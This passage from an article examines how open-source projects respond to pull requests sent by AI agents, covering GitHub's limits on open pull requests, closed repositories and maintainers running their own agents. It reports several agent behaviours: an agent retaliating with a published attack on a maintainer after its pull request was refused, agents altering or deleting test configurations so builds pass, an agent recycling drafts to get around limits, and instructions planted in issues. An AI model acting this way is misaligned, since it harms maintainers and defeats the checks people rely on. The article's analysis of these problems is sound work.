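On 24 July, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent labelled the issue as a feature request. A second wrote a short test program to confirm that the feature was missing, then drafted a specification. A third wrote the code, opened a pull request, and ran a real search with wikipedia.org blocked to check that the model couldn't reach it. A fourth reviewed the change and found no concerns. Grammel then read the evidence and the code, and merged the change. The system later prepared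 versions of it for two older releases, which he also reviewed and merged.

A person approves the code, but the agents post comments and open pull requests before anyone has read them. This is a smaller risk on a project the operators run themselves. Someone sending an agent to other people's projects could have it stop at a finished branch and let a person decide whether to open the pull request.

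Approval also means little if the agent can change the work afterwards. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026), an agent that helps approved pull requests get through the machine-learning library's tests, ties each approval to the exact state of the files and the text visible on the page at that moment. The agent stops if an untrusted person adds anything later. An operator who approves blog posts could likewise approve the exact wording.

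### Instructions and automatic tests

A project's written instructions may be the first check an agent encounters. Apache DataFusion's guidelines for agents list the formatting and checking commands to run before saving a change. Instructions like these have a reasonable chance of working because they add a step to the task. Yang and colleagues found that bans mostly don't work, but projects continue to write them. *Automated Code and AI*, the policy of the Python data library Ibis, prohibits agents that submit code without human review and asks people not to let language models speak for them. A ban still gives maintainers grounds to close a pull request quickly without arguing about the code.

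Automated tests can screen pull requests without the agent's cooperation. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that pull requests haven't been a problem for curl, a widely used data-transfer program, because nobody reviews one until it passes all 200 automated test jobs. Curl did have trouble with AI-generated security reports, which have no such filter, and in January it stopped paying rewards for them.

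Tests catch broken code but not unwanted changes. Rathbun's reduced version, for example, passed matplotlib's tests. Agents can also tamper with the tests. Raskin and colleagues found one flagged pull request that changed the test workflow to make the build pass, and another that removed the test configuration.

Some projects use bots to check the request itself. In the same sample, bots closed 5.9% of the requests, most often because the description didn't follow the project's template or because it looked AI-generated. One bot asked for a screenshot or video from anybody who was human and had tested the change. The template check may favour agents, because an agent can fill in a template more reliably than a hurried beginner.

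### GitHub's limits

On 13 February, two days after the attack on Shambaugh, GitHub began letting maintainers turn pull requests off or allow only collaborators, the people with write access, to open them (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Under the second setting, other people can still read and comment on existing pull requests.

In June, GitHub added a less drastic setting that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each user without write access can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts don't count, and maintainers can add trusted contributors to a bypass list. Since August, GitHub has let organisations apply one limit across all their repositories.

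In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, GitHub argues that limiting pull requests makes contributors choose which changes deserve review. Requests opened by an AI agent count towards the user's limit. The post quotes three satisfied maintainers. One, from AutoGPT, says the limit helped the team want to review pull requests again. Another works on OpenClaw, which had to build its own bots to fight spam. But GitHub chose these quotations to promote a new feature, and the post has no figures comparing projects before and after they set a limit.

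A limit on open pull requests controls how many are waiting, not how many arrive, because each closure lets the sender open another. If a project allows three open requests and closes each in six and a half hours, the median for flagged requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample, one account could send about 11 a day (3 × 24 ÷ 6.5). Most accounts in that sample opened only one flagged request, so a limit would not have affected them.

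The limit wouldn't have affected Rathbun at matplotlib either, because the agent needed only one pull request to start the dispute. Rathbun also routinely turned old pull requests back into drafts, which would have freed its allowance. GitHub acknowledges that a limit on one repository doesn't stop someone who submits to hundreds of repositories, and it was still exploring ways to catch this when it published the post.

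SciPy, the scientific computing library, has tried a generous limit of seven open pull requests. Evgeni, in *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, reports no known harm and no known significant benefit from it. He thinks a tighter limit would probably do more, but as an occasional contributor to another project, he found its limit of one unwelcoming. Rouault (2026), in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, chose a limit of three for MapServer, a program for publishing maps online, because it was getting agent-submitted pull requests that he was unwilling to review.

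### What changed at DataFusion

As one of several measures, DataFusion moved most automated testing of outside pull requests to the contributor's own fork, where it uses the contributor's computing allowance. According to Lamb, this cut the wait in the main repository from hours to minutes. Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* explains that the full tests run again in the main repository just before a merge, so a contributor can't get bad code in by tampering with their fork.

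This shifts only the computing cost back to the sender. To save reviewers' time, DataFusion limited outsiders to three open pull requests, told agents not to submit without meaningful human oversight, and wrote a script to identify accounts that send many requests with apparently little effort. Maintainers now close those accounts' requests much sooner if the author ignores comments or pastes in unedited AI replies.

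Lamb gives no separate figures for these measures. The continued rise in open requests doesn't prove that the measures failed, since the number might have risen faster without them. He also reports that some maintainers seem to approve requests because a coding agent has approved them, which no limit on outsiders would fix. He now reviews approved requests himself before they are merged. In one case, he repeatedly asked the author to read the code comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

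### Projects closed to outside code

In January, tldraw, a drawing tool with public source code, announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) objects to requests from people who don't know the project well enough to tell whether a change makes sense. Many of these requests looked good and passed the tests, and his team had begun merging some. He doesn't object to AI-written code and expects his own team to use AI.

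Part of the problem came from an AI command Ruiz used to turn his hasty notes into well-written issues, which sometimes invented bugs. Outsiders' AI tools then wrote fixes for these nonexistent bugs. In the past, nobody would have spent a day working on a vague note. Ruiz concludes that if code is easy to write and bad work is hard to recognise, outside code probably does a project more harm than good.

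Outsiders can still open issues at tldraw. Its *Contributing* page suggests that anyone with a useful code example put it in their own fork and link to it from an issue. When Flue, a framework for building agents, closes pull requests, it turns proposed fixes into issues and feature requests into discussions, according to Latent Space, an AI engineering publication. Flue's maintainers then decide what to build, and their own agents do most of the work.

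Closing pull requests would have kept Rathbun's code out of matplotlib's review queue, but an agent can also flood an issue tracker or a discussion page. Chiang notes that GitHub has let projects restrict new issues to collaborators since June. He worries more about that option than about the limits on code, because people who don't program report problems mainly through issues.

### Maintainers' own agents

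The projects most enthusiastic about agents often prefer to run the agents themselves. In a video quoted by Latent Space, Grammel argues that his team can learn to trust one agent that has a carefully tuned prompt and a record of fixing a certain kind of bug. A stranger's agent has no such record with the team, and checking its work takes longer. Ruiz similarly argues that if an issue is clear enough for an outsider's agent to solve, the maintainer can give it to their own agent.

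Supporters also argue that people alone can't keep up. By late June, the AI SDK had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Grammel and Dodds report that after about four weeks, their agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests merged each week and had handled over 75% of the issues closed in July. Open issues fell about 17%, from 1,022 to 844, by early August. The team also began updating older releases, which it had neglected because the work was too tedious.

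These are large gains, and users benefit from fixes nobody had time to make. But the evidence comes from a company that sells the infrastructure the agents run on, and the post ends with an invitation to deploy a similar system. Grammel and Dodds don't report how many closed issues people had to reopen, or how many merged changes caused new bugs.

Fred Schott, who created Flue and the web framework Astro, describes a similar change at Astro. For five years, issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them. Agents now reproduce each bug and ask the person who reported it to try the proposed fix before a maintainer looks. The reporter is well placed to tell whether the problem is gone.

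A project that runs its own agents still must handle hostile input, because those agents read issues and comments that anyone can write. Vercel runs each agent in a separate sandbox that holds only the credentials needed for its task, and restricts the agent's network access. Planted instructions could still affect what an agent proposes or posts, but these limits make it harder for them to affect anything beyond that task.

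The case for maintainers' agents doesn't easily apply to an unattended agent like Rathbun. Vercel chooses its agents' tasks, pays for the computing, can switch the agents off and has staff who answer for what they merge. An outside operator could offer some of this, but only to a project that knew who the operator was and wanted the help.

### People caught by the filters

Several of these checks use an account's history to judge whether to trust it. According to Chiang, since October GitHub has let projects exempt people from the limit on open requests if their accounts are old enough or the project has already merged enough of their requests. Lamb favours established accounts, meaning those that are more than a year old and have a reasonable history elsewhere. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers cited the author's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 82 requests. A bot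 at Hugging Face's Transformers library flags new accounts and those that have copied an unusual number of repositories in a day.

A filter on account age would probably have blocked Rathbun, if the account was as new as the agent seems to have been. It would also have blocked a student who joined GitHub that week to try a "good first issue". The agent could get past the filter by waiting until its account was old enough, but the same wait might make the student lose interest.

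Other rules exclude newcomers more directly. Godot Engine's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) announces that people with three or fewer merged pull requests will need permission before proposing new features or major restructuring. They can still build a record by fixing bugs and improving documentation. Joplin, a note-taking app, closed pull requests from new contributors without review. In a reply to Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had been contributing for a year asked whether they could still contribute.

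Ruiz's history shows what a closed project may lose. One of his first big contributions was a set of arrowheads for Excalidraw, another drawing tool. The maintainers closed his first pull request and directed him to discuss the idea in an issue. He worked out the design with them over several rounds, and they merged a new version. At tldraw today, a newcomer could join the discussion but couldn't write the code. Schott sees a risk in limiting contributors this way, because the few people who know the project well may one day be unavailable.

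Account history is also weak protection against a patient attacker. Chiang points out that the attackers behind the XZ backdoor and Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread through software packages, released their code from accounts that projects already trusted. He thinks the new limits address the number of requests but not the problem of trust.

### After the refusal

The attack at matplotlib came after the project's own check had worked. Limits, closed repositories and quick rejections produce more refusals, and an agent that treats a refusal as an injustice may respond with a protest or an attack, although protests were rare in Raskin and colleagues' sample.

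A blocked button or an automatic closure might be safer than a personal reply, because it gives the agent no obvious individual to target. No one appears to have tested this, and an agent could still look up who runs the project. Human contributors would also learn less from a form message than from a maintainer's explanation.

Once an agent has posted an attack, a project can hide the comments and block the account. Since April 2026, GitHub has also let moderators classify hidden comments as low quality. But a project can't remove a post from the agent's own website. Matplotlib's maintainers could have deleted both comments linking to the attack on Shambaugh, but the post would have stayed online until the operator or the site's host removed it.
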